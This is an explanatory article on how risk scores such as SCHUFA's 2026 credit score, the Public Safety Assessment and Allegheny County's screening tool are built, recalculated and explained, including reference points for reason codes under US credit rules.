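# Explaining a risk score: what its weights tell a reviewer, and what they leave unexplained about one person's case

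## What a risk score is and what its reviewer has to judge

A risk score is a number, calculated from facts about a person, that estimates how likely an event is, such as a missed loan payment, a missed court date or a fraudulent benefit claim. Companies and public bodies use the score to help decide how to treat the person before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

The estimate is based on what happened to other people. *What We Mean By Risk*, a guide from the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, compares the method to car insurance. An insurer cannot know which customers will crash, but it can find that age and driving record were associated with crashes among past customers. Similarly, a "high-risk" label in a court file means that a large number of people with the same characteristics reoffended. It does not establish whether this person will reoffend or how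 serious the offence would be.

Lenders have long used such scores to assess credit, and in Germany the credit bureau SCHUFA supplies them. In many US courts, judges deciding whether to release someone before trial see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which turns nine facts about age, charges and court history into scores. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to pick out some requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit, for a fraud check before payment.

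### From recorded data to the predicted event

Several steps lie between an entry in a file and a decision about a person, and different people are responsible for different steps. The tool in Pennsylvania has all of these steps, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes them in a summary of research on the tool.

| Step | In Allegheny County | What "why did this happen?" means at this step |
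|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | County records on the people named in a report | Why is this entry in the file, and is it true? |
| Factors | Inputs drawn from the records, such as earlier referrals | Why does this fact count? |
| Score | A number from 1 to 20 | Why this number and not a lower one? |
| Band or cut-off | 18 to 20, with a child under 16 at home: "high-risk protocol" | Why does the line lie here? |
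| Recommendation | The software's default becomes "investigate" | Why does this band lead to this action? |
| Decision | Staff accept the default, or a supervisor overrides it | Why did they agree or disagree? |
| Predicted event | A judge orders the child's removal from home within two years | Did it happen, and is it the event that matters? |

The same answers can produce different scores, because a tool's designers choose how to turn answers into points. Hamilton's short lesson *How Risk Scores Are Built* describes two common methods. Some tools give every item the same value, so that a worker can add up the answers by hand. Others give an item more or fewer points according to how it relates to the outcome.

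A cut-off is the score at which the decision changes, and a band is a range of scores that share a label. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* uses the example of a made-up tool that scores people's risk of reoffending from 0 to 8, where 0 to 2 is low, 3 to 5 is moderate and 6 to 8 is high. In this example, 60% of people who scored 6 reoffended, compared with 80% of the high-risk band as a whole. An official who sees that someone scored 6 will therefore get a different impression from one who sees only that the person is "high risk". There is little research on where to put cut-offs, according to the guide, and it advises agencies to consider how many high-risk people they have the resources to manage, so a person just above the cut-off may be labelled "high risk" partly because of the agency's staffing budget.

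Labels can mislead by much more than that. The pretrial tool in the US federal courts has five levels. Fewer than 20% of the people in the highest level face a new charge while on release, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a journalistic explainer, but a judge might take level 5 to mean an 80 to 100% chance of trouble.

Local policy usually determines which action follows from a band. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by the group that helps courts use the PSA, states that the assessment recommends neither release nor detention. Each jurisdiction writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. Two defendants with identical scores in different counties may therefore face different conditions, for reasons that are not in the scoring formula. The judge, who may also read the arresting officer's report and hear from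 both sides, makes the final decision.

How much the score matters at that point varies a great deal. In an early study of the Allegheny tool, supervisors overrode the software in about a quarter of the cases it had marked for mandatory investigation. In Britain, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions' public record of the tool, the employee who checks a flagged request sees no risk rating and isn't told that a model flagged it. The department also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias in the people checking. The score explains why an employee checked a flagged request before payment, but the reasons for refusing it have to come from what the employee found.

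Official statements about these systems need careful reading for the same reason. In October 2026, the British government said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that the department does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. But the advances model sends requests to staff because of their estimated fraud risk, so the statement seems true only if a check before payment does not count as an investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions.

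The last step is the predicted event. Developers can only train a model on events that somebody recorded, and those may differ from the events that matter. Many criminal justice tools predict rearrest within two years, but as The Appeal points out, many crimes lead to no arrest, and police arrest people who have committed no crime. Allegheny County describes its predicted event in two ways. The Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, while the research summary gives the predicted event as removal from home by a judge. These events differ because a judge can remove a child who would have been safe, and some harm never comes to a judge's attention. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment of its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*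 (2025), counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses the requested payment, so the model's measured success depends on the judgement of the people who receive its referrals.

### Explaining the model and explaining one result

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across everyone it scores. A local explanation describes how the model reached one person's result.

An invented lender gives an applicant 5 points for each credit enquiry in the past year, 15 for each missed payment and 10 for a bank account less than two years old, and it refuses anyone with 30 points or more. The points for each item are the weights. They are the same for everyone, so publishing them gives a global explanation. One applicant, Mara, has two enquiries, one missed payment and a new account, so her score is 10 + 15 + 10 = 35 and the lender refuses her. The three figures in that sum are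 a local explanation, which compares Mara with someone who has no enquiries, no missed payments and an older account. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for simple models, between the weights, which give the global view, and each weight multiplied by the person's own value, which gives the local one.

The lender's model is additive, meaning that the score is a plain sum of one term per factor. The terms do not have to be fixed points per item. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes additive models that learn a separate curve for each factor, so that a fifth enquiry might cost more than a first. In symbols,

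score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant, x₁ is the value of the first factor and f₁ is the rule that turns this value into points. A reader can look at each term without knowing anything about the others.

That stops being true when there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Suppose the lender doubles the points for enquiries, from 5 to 10 each, for anyone who has missed a payment. Mara's score rises to 20 + 15 + 10 = 45. Without the missed payment it would be 25 points lower, without the enquiries 20 lower, and with an older account 10 lower. These differences add up to 55, but the score is only 45. Ten of Mara's points depend on her having both the enquiries and the missed payment, so they are counted in both differences. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* handles this by giving the pair its own term, in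 addition to the constant and the terms for single factors. How to split that term between the two factors is a problem for feature attribution, the family of methods that divide one prediction among its factors.

Interactions occur in simple published tables as well as in complicated software. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists "current violent offense and 20 years old or younger" as a factor in the score for a new violent arrest. Age does not otherwise affect that score, so being 19 adds points for a defendant charged with a violent offense but not for one charged with theft.

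### Four questions about a scored decision

The reviewer of such a decision may be a caseworker, an appeals officer, an auditor, a judge or the person with the score, and each starts from a different position. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that researchers interviewed the county's call screeners and found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and that some reran it with slightly different data to try to find out. An appeals officer handling a refused Universal Credit advance follows the standard procedure, with no separate process for the model.

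An auditor usually sees patterns across many cases. The Department for Work and Pensions found that the model was 2.8 times as likely to flag requests from people aged 55 to 65 as requests from people aged 35 to 44, but staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests as the younger group's. The department took this as a reason to retrain the model. An appeals officer cannot tell from this pattern whether the refusal of a particular 60-year-old was a mistake.

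Whoever the reviewer is, there are four things to find out:

1. Was the score calculated correctly?
2. What moved it?
3. Did it decide the case?
4. Was the decision right?

Under the lender's original rules, without the interaction, anyone who has the weights and Mara's file can confirm that her points come to 35. An applicant with seven enquiries, a clean payment record and an old account also scores 35, so the total alone does not show what produced it. *Same Score, Different Person*, a lesson for users of criminal justice tools, describes an equivalent case in which two people have equal totals, one because of a longer history and the other because of recent problems with drugs or work.

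Even if the reviewer then establishes that the missed payment was the largest item in Mara's score, they still may not know whether the score decided her case. If the lender also turns away everyone below a minimum income, and Mara earns less than that, it would have refused her even with a score of zero. Staff who use their own judgement can also reach a decision that doesn't depend on the score. During the Allegheny tool's first year, a fault caused the software to show some wrong scores, and researchers later found that the screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores better than the ones on their screens. So a miscalculated score need not change the decision. That finding describes the overall pattern, so a family with a wrong score would still need to know what happened in its own case.

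In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected to his prison sentence because the judge had received a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. According to The Appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that it was enough for Loomis to be able to challenge the facts behind the score and present evidence that the score was wrong for him. The court also found that the score had not determined the sentence. Loomis could dispute the inputs, but he could not recalculate the score.

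Suppose, finally, that Mara's income is high enough and she was refused because of her score. The refusal could still be wrong, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates two ways in which it could be. The lender wants to know whether Mara would repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the lender relies on factors and a threshold, and accepts that it will make some mistakes. Mara may have been refused even though she would have repaid. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's made-up tool, 40 of every 100 people with a score of 6 did not reoffend, even though their scores were calculated correctly. A lender has the added difficulty that an applicant who is refused a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it.

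The refusal may also be wrong by the lender's own standard. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, Mara's score should have been 20, well under the cut-off. The lender added the recorded points correctly, the missed payment raised her score, and the score decided the case, but the lender would still have refused someone its own policy accepts.

What Mara should do next depends on which of these situations she is in. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and changing her circumstances to get a better one. For example, she could wait until her account is two years old and her score falls to 25. The alternative is contestation, which means arguing that the decision was wrong when the lender made it. She could do this by proving that the missed payment was never hers.

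## Recalculating a score and reading its published weights

Mara and her lender are invented, but people in Germany can now do the same kind of sum with a real credit score. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that uses twelve factors, which it calls criteria. The model it replaced used around 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Each factor earns points, which add up to a total between 100 and 999. A higher total is better, whereas points at Mara's lender counted against her.

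SCHUFA promises that people can calculate the new score from their own data "without any statistical expertise". That seems true for most people. They can see their data free of charge in an online account, look up the points and add them up.

### Adding up one person's points

The table below gives the range of points for each factor, along with the record of Jonas, an invented customer. Nine of the ranges come from SCHUFA's explanations of the individual criteria. The other three, which concern instalment loans and credit lines (loans that a customer can draw on and repay at will), come from a list of SCHUFA's ranges that Jäger (2026) compiled for consumers in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*.

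| Factor | Possible points | Jonas's record | Jonas's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 10½ years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | 7 years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 1 year and 20 days | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 to 36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Bank account and credit card enquiries, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | One | 82 |
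| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Three, two of them in the same week | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0 to 66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | 2 years | 61 |
| Credit status | 0 to 19 | One instalment loan still open | 0 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0 to 55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | Reported to SCHUFA | 38 |
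| Total | 100 to 999 | | 732 |

The lowest values add up to 100 and the highest to 999, the two ends of SCHUFA's scale, so the table does not seem to be missing a factor or a constant.

Recalculating the score is mostly a matter of checking dates. Three online shops enquired about Jonas, two of them within 28 days. SCHUFA counts enquiries that close together as one, so he has two enquiries and gets 71 points. A reviewer who counted three would give him 40 points and a total of 701 instead of the correct 732. According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners in Germany, SCHUFA rates 732 as "good" (709 to 775) and 701 as "acceptable" (642 to 708). The reviewer could trace the error from its size, because 31 points is the difference between having two enquiries and having three.

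The rule is harder to apply to a series of enquiries. If shops enquire on 1 March, 20 March and 10 April, each enquiry falls within 28 days of the next, but the first and last are 40 days apart. As SCHUFA words the rule, these could count as one enquiry or as two.

Jonas has lived at his address for more than a year, but SCHUFA keeps people in the lower category until 30 days after the first year, so he still gets the 6 points for the "seven months or more" category. According to Huertas, the account updates data and scores at the start of each quarter, so a reviewer should calculate the ages as of that date.

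Some entries are narrower or broader than their names suggest. For the age of the oldest credit card, SCHUFA only considers cards with a credit limit, so an old debit card doesn't count. "Bank contracts" include credit cards, leases and loans as well as current accounts with an overdraft.

Payment defaults are the one factor for which adding up the points may not give the score. SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone without a default. Someone who has settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. While a default is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the default exists. It also states that an enquiry from a debt collection company lowers the score for twelve months, but its list of points has no value for such an enquiry. Someone with one in their file would have to ask how many points they lost because of it.

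### What a correct total establishes

If Jonas's account also shows 732, he knows that SCHUFA added the points correctly and used the twelve factors it says it uses. He also knows which way each factor can move the score and by how much. Moving house, for instance, can lower a score by at most 94 points.

He doesn't know why the factors have these values. SCHUFA says it rewards property loans because people who have them default less often. That explains why a property loan earns points, but not why it earns 55 rather than 35 or 75.

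He also cannot tell how many people with 732 points fail to pay. SCHUFA's older scores were percentages, which it dropped "for the sake of clarity". Points are easier to add up, but a total of 732 does not mean a probability of 73.2%.

The lender may also have used a different score. When the new score came out, around 25 percent of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores were using it, and companies have until the end of 2028 to switch. Companies can also request additional credit data, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

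Many people have found their new scores baffling even though the points are public. vzbv's June study, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), collects complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May. Some people's scores had fallen although their finances had not changed. Others had asked SCHUFA for an explanation and received only general information about the procedure. One person who asked for a review learned that the score was correct and could not be changed, but this answer addressed only the arithmetic.

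One complaint came from a man who said he had more than 300,000 euros available at any time and no debts. He scored 695, which is rated "acceptable". None of the twelve factors measures savings or income, so his money could not raise his score, and he lost 55 points for having no property loan.

The published ranges narrow down where he lost the rest. If he has never had a default, a credit line or an instalment loan, he gets 264 points for the clean payment record, 36 for having no credit line, and 66, 61 and 9 for the three factors about instalment loans, for a total of 436. On that assumption, he got 259 of the 498 points available from the remaining six factors: the ages of his bank contract, credit card and address, the two kinds of enquiry, and the identity check. Only his file would show on which of these he lost the other 239.

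His case shows that the score leaves out something most people would consider relevant. SCHUFA's model gives the same score to everyone with his twelve values. Most of them presumably don't have 300,000 euros, so 695 could still be a good estimate for the group.

The study can't show how common such cases are either. vzbv notes that the advice centres describe particularly striking cases, which can't be used to estimate frequency among people seeking advice or in the whole population. Huertas reports figures published by SCHUFA, in which 83 percent of consumers stay in the same band under the new score, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down. Eight percent is a fairly small share, but applied to all of the roughly 68 million people in SCHUFA's files, it would be more than five million.

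Young people's scores are a similar case. A 22-year-old complained that the score treats the normal circumstances of his age as risks, since he could not yet have an old contract or a long-standing address. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the top two bands, which is compatible with his complaint.

### Where the points come from

Credit agencies usually get their weights from logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. CRIF, another agency in Germany, uses it. SCHUFA's explanations of the twelve factors don't include how the weights were derived, so the usual method described here may differ from SCHUFA's.

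A developer begins with records of people whose outcome is already known. For each person the records contain the factors as they stood on some past date, and whether the person defaulted in the period after it. A program then searches for the coefficients that make these outcomes most probable. A coefficient is a weight before anyone has converted it into points. The model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

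where p is the probability of default, x₁ to xₙ are the factors, β₁ to βₙ are their coefficients and β₀ is a constant. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of default. At a risk of 20%, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one person who defaults for every four who pay. The natural logarithm of the odds, on the left of the equation, is called the log-odds.

The model adds up log-odds because probabilities do not add up well. If each missed payment simply added 15 percentage points, someone with seven of them would have a risk of over 100%. Log-odds can take any value, and every value converts back into a probability between 0 and 1:

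p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

The same weight changes the risk by different amounts for different people, because the change depends on each person's starting risk. If the coefficient for a missed payment is 0.7, one missed payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2.01.

- If the risk was 2%, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0411, and the risk rises to about 4%.
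- If the risk was 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 2.01, and the risk rises to about 67%.

The missed payment adds 2 percentage points in one case and 17 in the other, so "a missed payment doubles the risk" is a fair summary for people at low risk but badly wrong for those at high risk.

To get from coefficients to a scorecard, the developer decides how many points should correspond to a halving of the odds. If the answer is 20, then

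points = −(20 / ln 2) × β × x

and a missed payment with a coefficient of 0.7 costs 20 points. The minus sign makes high scores good. The developer then rounds the results, and usually shifts them so that nobody sees negative numbers.

Factors such as age or number of enquiries often get a separate coefficient for each category. For bank and card enquiries, SCHUFA gives 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and 0 for three or more, so each enquiry up to the third takes off slightly more points than the one before (35, then 38, then 44).

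To turn a total back into a risk, a reviewer needs to know how many points halve the odds of default and what the risk is at one particular total. A table of points does not contain either number. If SCHUFA's points follow the usual method, a reviewer could work out both from the default rates at two different totals.

### Score bands and risk

The bands span different numbers of points, and without those rates a reader may wrongly treat them as equal steps from low risk to high. The table below uses the bands that Expatica lists, which it describes in words ("average risk of payment default", for example) without giving rates. The risks in the last column are invented. They assume that 4% of people with 642 points default, and that the odds of default halve with every additional 67 points.

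| Band | Points | Width in points | Invented risk, from lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 100 to 641 | 542 | 92% to 4% |
| Acceptable | 642 to 708 | 67 | 4% to 2% |
| Good | 709 to 775 | 67 | 2% to 1% |
| Outstanding | 776 to 999 | 224 | 1% to 0.1% |

On this scale, someone with 300 points has a risk of about 59% and someone with 640 has a risk of about 4%, yet both are in the "sufficient" band. Someone with 642 is in a different band from someone with 640, though their risks are almost the same. Going from the bottom of "acceptable" to the bottom of "good" lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and the next 67 points on the scale lower it by only 1 percentage point.

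The true figures could be different. With the same points and bands, the odds might halve every 100 points, or 10% of people with 642 points might default. Jonas's 732 would then mean a different risk, but his recalculation would still give 732.

### Comparing one weight with another

Raw coefficients depend on the units of their factors. Suppose a lender's model has a coefficient of 0.2 for each enquiry and −0.00002 for each euro of annual income. An extra 10,000 euros of income exactly offsets one enquiry, even though the income coefficient looks negligible. If the lender recorded income in thousands of euros, the coefficient would be −0.02, and everyone's score would stay the same.

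SCHUFA measures all its factors in points, which removes this problem, but the reader must still decide what to compare. SCHUFA says enquiries now have a weighting of around 20%, half their weighting in its score for banks. This figure seems to come from adding the maximum points for the two kinds of enquiry (117 + 99 = 216) and dividing by 999, which gives 22%. By the same measure, payment defaults have a weighting of 26% and matter more than enquiries.

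But everyone who has a score gets at least 100 points for payment defaults, so this factor can make a difference of at most 164 points between two people, or 18% of the scale's 899-point range. Enquiries can make a difference of up to 216 points, or 24%, so they matter more by this measure. Someone with an unpaid default has no score, which is the most serious effect of a default and is not included in either percentage.

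A reviewer can also look at how much a factor varies. If almost everyone has the full 264 points for payment defaults, the factor explains little of the difference between people's scores, however many points it carries. Developers often account for this by multiplying each coefficient by its factor's standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread. The result describes the population the developer used, so a factor that hardly varies there may still be decisive for one person.

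### Factors that overlap

The factors in a score are often correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. Because SCHUFA counts credit cards as bank contracts, someone whose first contract was a credit card has the same age counted under two factors. After ten years, that card would add 123 points to the score, 49 as a bank contract and 74 as a credit card.

Correlation makes it hard to say how much weight each factor deserves. Take an invented developer whose records are almost entirely of people with a card exactly as old as their oldest contract. Three scorecards would fit these records about equally well:

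- 3 points for each year of the contract's age, and none for the card
- 3 points for each year of the card's age, and none for the contract
- 1.5 points for each year of either

Someone whose contract and card are both ten years old gets 30 points on each of the three scorecards. Someone with a 20-year-old contract and a two-year-old card gets 60, 6 or 33, depending on the scorecard. Which scorecard the program chooses depends on the few people in the records whose contract and card differ in age, so a new sample with a few different people could change the choice.

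The weights also depend on how the model was fitted. Many developers add a penalty for large coefficients to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. With one common penalty, called ridge, two identical factors share the weight equally. With another, called lasso, the program usually gives all of it to one factor and none to the other. So a weight of zero doesn't show that a factor is unrelated to default, because a similar factor may have received the weight instead.

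Overlap also means that a single event can change several factors, so no single row of the table shows its full effect. Someone without a credit card gets 24 points for the age of their oldest card, and someone with a new card gets none. If a person with an old current account and no recent enquiries takes out a first credit card, they lose those 24 points and another 35 for the enquiry, or 59 in all, but the row for credit cards shows only the 24.

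### Weights are not causes

A weight describes how the score changes with a factor, but the person's risk may not change with it. For example, taking out a property loan adds 55 points. SCHUFA explains that banks check applicants for these loans in particular detail, and that people who get one usually have stable finances. By this explanation, stable finances lead to both the loan and the reliable payments. The loan itself doesn't make anyone's finances more stable, and it leaves them with a large debt.

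The identity check is an even clearer case. According to SCHUFA, a person's score improves by 38 points as soon as someone reports the check, even though the person's income and bills have not changed.

SCHUFA advises people who want a better score to apply for new accounts and cards within a limited period, because it counts enquiries made within 28 days as one. Someone who opens two accounts within 28 days will have a better score than someone who opens the same two accounts six months apart, but this gives no reason to think that the first person is more likely to pay.

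A participant in vzbv's study asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA would answer that people who have recently moved get into payment difficulties more often. This describes a group, and it could be true even if moving itself had no effect. People may move because they have lost a job or separated from a partner, and these events could cause the missed payments. Someone who moved for a better-paid job loses the same points.

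The weight is not necessarily a mistake, because a factor can help predict an outcome without causing it, as long as the relationship between them holds. But if many people took out the product only to gain points, having it would become a weaker sign of stable finances, and the developer would have to estimate the weights again.

### A large weight on an unrelated factor

A suppressor variable is a factor that improves a prediction by cancelling out noise in another factor. It can have a large weight even if, unlike the factors discussed so far, it is unrelated to default.

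Suppose that a lender wants to know how many credit enquiries a person has caused by being short of money. Call this number z, and assume that the risk of default depends only on z. The person's file also contains enquiries from price-comparison sites, which have nothing to do with money trouble. Call their number d. The lender cannot observe z directly. It records two factors:

- x₁ = z + d, the total number of enquiries
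- x₂ = d, the number from comparison sites

Since x₁ − x₂ = z, the best possible score is x₁ − x₂. Its weights, +1 and −1, are equal in size. An example with four invented people shows how useful each factor is by itself.

| Person | z | d | x₁ | x₂ | Score, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cem | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dora | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

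The average of z is 2 for Ada and Cem, who have one comparison-site enquiry each, and also for Ben and Dora, who have five each. So x₂ alone does not help predict who is likely to default. The total x₁ does help, but it includes comparison-site enquiries, which make Ben look riskier than Cem when he is safer. In this table x₁ accounts for a fifth of the variation in z, x₂ for none, and the two together for all of it.

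Each visit to a comparison site adds one to x₁ and one to x₂, so the score doesn't change. A reviewer who saw only the weights would probably conclude instead that using comparison sites is a sign of reliability. They might tell Ben that his five visits improved his score, or advise Ada to make a few more.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (2014). A sensor that picks up only background noise can get a large weight because the model subtracts its signal from another sensor's. Wilming and colleagues analysed a similar case with two factors in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). They found that several popular feature attribution methods also treat the suppressor, the factor that only helps cancel noise, as important.

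For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed looking at each factor's covariance with the score, which measures how the two vary together. In the table above, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The covariances give different information from the weights. The lender uses x₂, and anyone recalculating the score needs it, but x₂ is not a sign of what the score measures.

A reviewer who has only the published table can't calculate covariances, because that takes the records of many people. The developer has those records, so a reviewer who doubts what a weight means can ask the developer for the default rate among people at each value of that factor, which is simpler than a covariance. If the rate is about the same at every value, as it would be for x₂, the factor by itself is no evidence of whether a person will default, whatever its weight.

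## Finding which factors moved one person's score

A factor can have a large weight and predict default well without contributing to one person's refusal. How many points an applicant lost because of that factor depends on its weight, her record, and whom the reviewer compares her with.

For an additive model in which each factor has a single weight, the formula is

contribution = weight × (person's value − reference value)

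Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each month at the current address, up to 50 months, and an applicant has lived at hers for 25 months. This factor contributes 2 × (25 − 45) = −40 points to her score relative to someone who has 45 months. It contributes zero relative to someone who also has 25 months, and would still do so if the lender gave 10 points a month.

The contributions of all the factors add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference score. The model's constant is in both scores and cancels out. If a reviewer adds up the contributions and gets a different total, someone has left out a factor or mixed two reference points.

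Some factors, like SCHUFA's, earn a set number of points for each category and have no single weight, so the reviewer calculates each factor's contribution by subtracting the reference points from the person's points. If the reference is a group's average, the reviewer should average the group's points, not its values. In a group where half the people have no bank or card enquiries (117 points) and half have four (0 points), the average is 58.5 points. The average number of enquiries, two, would earn only 44 points, and contributions calculated from 44 would not add up to the difference between the person's score and the group's average score.

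### One applicant and three reference points

Rosa, an invented applicant, wants a loan from a lender that uses four factors and accepts anyone with at least 350 points. She scores 310, so the lender refuses her. The table compares her with the maximum, the average of all applicants, and the average of applicants who scored just above the cut-off. Her contributions are in brackets.

| Factor | Rosa | Maximum | All applicants | Just above the cut-off |
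|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 200 | 200 (0) | 160 (+40) | 175 (+25) |
| Account age | 20 | 80 (−60) | 30 (−10) | 55 (−35) |
| Enquiries | 40 | 120 (−80) | 60 (−20) | 55 (−15) |
| Time at address | 50 | 100 (−50) | 90 (−40) | 70 (−20) |
| Total | 310 | 500 (−190) | 340 (−30) | 355 (−45) |

Missed payments are the heaviest factor, with 200 of the 500 possible points, and Rosa has the full 200. This factor therefore didn't lower her score relative to the maximum, and it raised her score relative to either average. A reviewer who knew only the weights might wrongly guess that she had missed some payments.

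A reviewer can correctly calculate three different main reasons for her refusal, depending on the comparison. The main reason is enquiries if the reviewer compares her with the maximum score, time at address if the comparison is with all applicants, and account age if it is with those who narrowly passed.

The two lists differ because only one compares Rosa's losses with the average applicant's. Rosa lost 80 points on enquiries, 20 more than the average applicant, and 50 on her address, 40 more than average. Enquiries therefore rank first when all her lost points are counted, but her address ranks first when only the points beyond the average loss are counted. In an additive model, changing the reference point shifts a factor's contribution by the same amount for everyone, so a reviewer who has both sets of reference points can convert one list into the other.

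### Which question each comparison answers

Comparing a score with the maximum suits someone who wants to know where they lost points. It is also the only one of the three comparisons that people can make for themselves from a published table, because the table contains no averages. Jonas's SCHUFA score of 732 is 267 points below the maximum. He lost 88 of those points because he moved recently and 55 because he has no property loan. He lost none for payment defaults, the factor with the most weight in SCHUFA's table.

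But almost nobody gets the maximum points on every factor, so this comparison produces negative reasons even for people with excellent records. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, a consumer page from the company behind the most familiar American credit score, people with scores in the high 700s or 800s are sometimes surprised to receive negative reasons, which generally show where they fell just short of the maximum. VantageScore's *Did You Know* gives a similar example for a rival score, of someone with 825 points, 25 below the maximum. The list correctly shows where a person lost points, but it can't explain a refusal, because someone with 825 points could get the same list and still get a loan.

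Comparing a person with all applicants shows what is unusual about that person. The average applicant scores 340, which is also below the cut-off, so the lender would still have refused Rosa if she had matched the average on every factor. Her address explains why she scored lower than the average applicant, but not why she didn't get the loan.

For that question, applicants just above the cut-off are a better reference point, because the lender accepted them and their totals are close to hers. Even with this comparison, changing the main factor alone may not change the result. If Rosa's account age had earned her that group's 55 points, she would have scored 345 and still been refused. Someone who wants to know what would have reversed the decision has to look for changes worth at least the 40 points she was short. A statement of such changes is called a counterfactual explanation.

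Other reference points are useful for narrower jobs. If Rosa thinks an entry is wrong, she can use the value she believes is correct as the reference point, which shows how many points the error took off her score. *SHAP in Practice*, a textbook chapter on explaining credit models, describes comparing two applicants directly as a debugging method that lenders rarely use in production. This comparison would also suit a complaint that a similar customer got the loan.

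The chapter advises lenders to choose one reference point, document it and keep it when they update the model, because a new reference point changes every past contribution. Without that record, a reviewer who finds different main reasons for two of Rosa's refusals can't tell whether her finances or the lender's reference point changed. If the reference point is an average, it can also change without the lender choosing a new one, when different people start applying.

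### How American lenders choose their reasons

In the United States, Rosa's lender would have to make this choice for every refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on them. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the "principal reasons" or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

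The CFPB's current commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to select reasons when the refusal comes from a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants. Both comparisons are in the table, so Rosa's lender could give either account age or time at address as her main reason and still follow the commentary.

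Lenders may also use any other method with "substantially similar" results. This matters because many apparently use the maximum as the reference point. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, who work for the credit bureau Equifax, calls "points below maximum" an industry standard. For a logistic regression, the method subtracts the person's value from the value that earns the most points, multiplies the difference by the coefficient and ranks the results. This is the contribution formula with the maximum as the reference point.

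All three methods pick out the same three factors for Rosa, but they rank them differently. The maximum puts enquiries first, while the CFPB's two methods put them second and third. A notice with three reasons would therefore contain the same items in a different order. The commentary doesn't define "substantially similar", so whether these results qualify depends on whether one compares the factors or their order. The choice of reference point has larger effects in models with more factors. Equifax's test models had 30 and 56, and a notice usually has room for four, so the choice can determine which factors an applicant is told about.

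McBurnett and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use only the applicant's own data. That would rule out both methods the CFPB describes, since each depends on other applicants' averages. A maximum has the advantage over an average that it stays the same when the mix of applicants changes. But the weights come from other people's records, so no explanation can use only the applicant's data.

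The notice contains much less than the table above. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a model letter for scored applications, tells the applicant that the system gives a numerical value to each item of information, and that the items did not earn enough points for approval. Rosa could learn that her address was a reason without learning that it earned her 50 points, or whose 90 points the lender compared those with.

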